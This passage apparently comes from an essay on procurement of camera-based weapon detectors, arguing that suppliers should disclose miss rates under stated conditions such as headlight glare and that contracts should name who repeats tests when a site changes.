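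A useful disclosure would give miss rates for stated conditions, because a buyer learns almost nothing from a warning that "lighting may affect performance". Suppose a supplier reported that its system missed 5 percent of handguns at 10 metres under 300 lux, but 40 percent with headlights facing the camera (these figures are invented). The installer could then check the site for such headlights, and the buyer could decide whether to move the camera or add another. The supplier would have to provide these results, the installer to compare them with the site, and the buyer to keep enough staff to respond when a camera is blinded.

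The contract should also name who repeats the tests. A supplier in another state won't notice that a neighbour has put up a floodlight, and the installer may not return for years. Security staff on site are the most likely to notice the new light, but only if somebody has told them that it can change what the detector misses.
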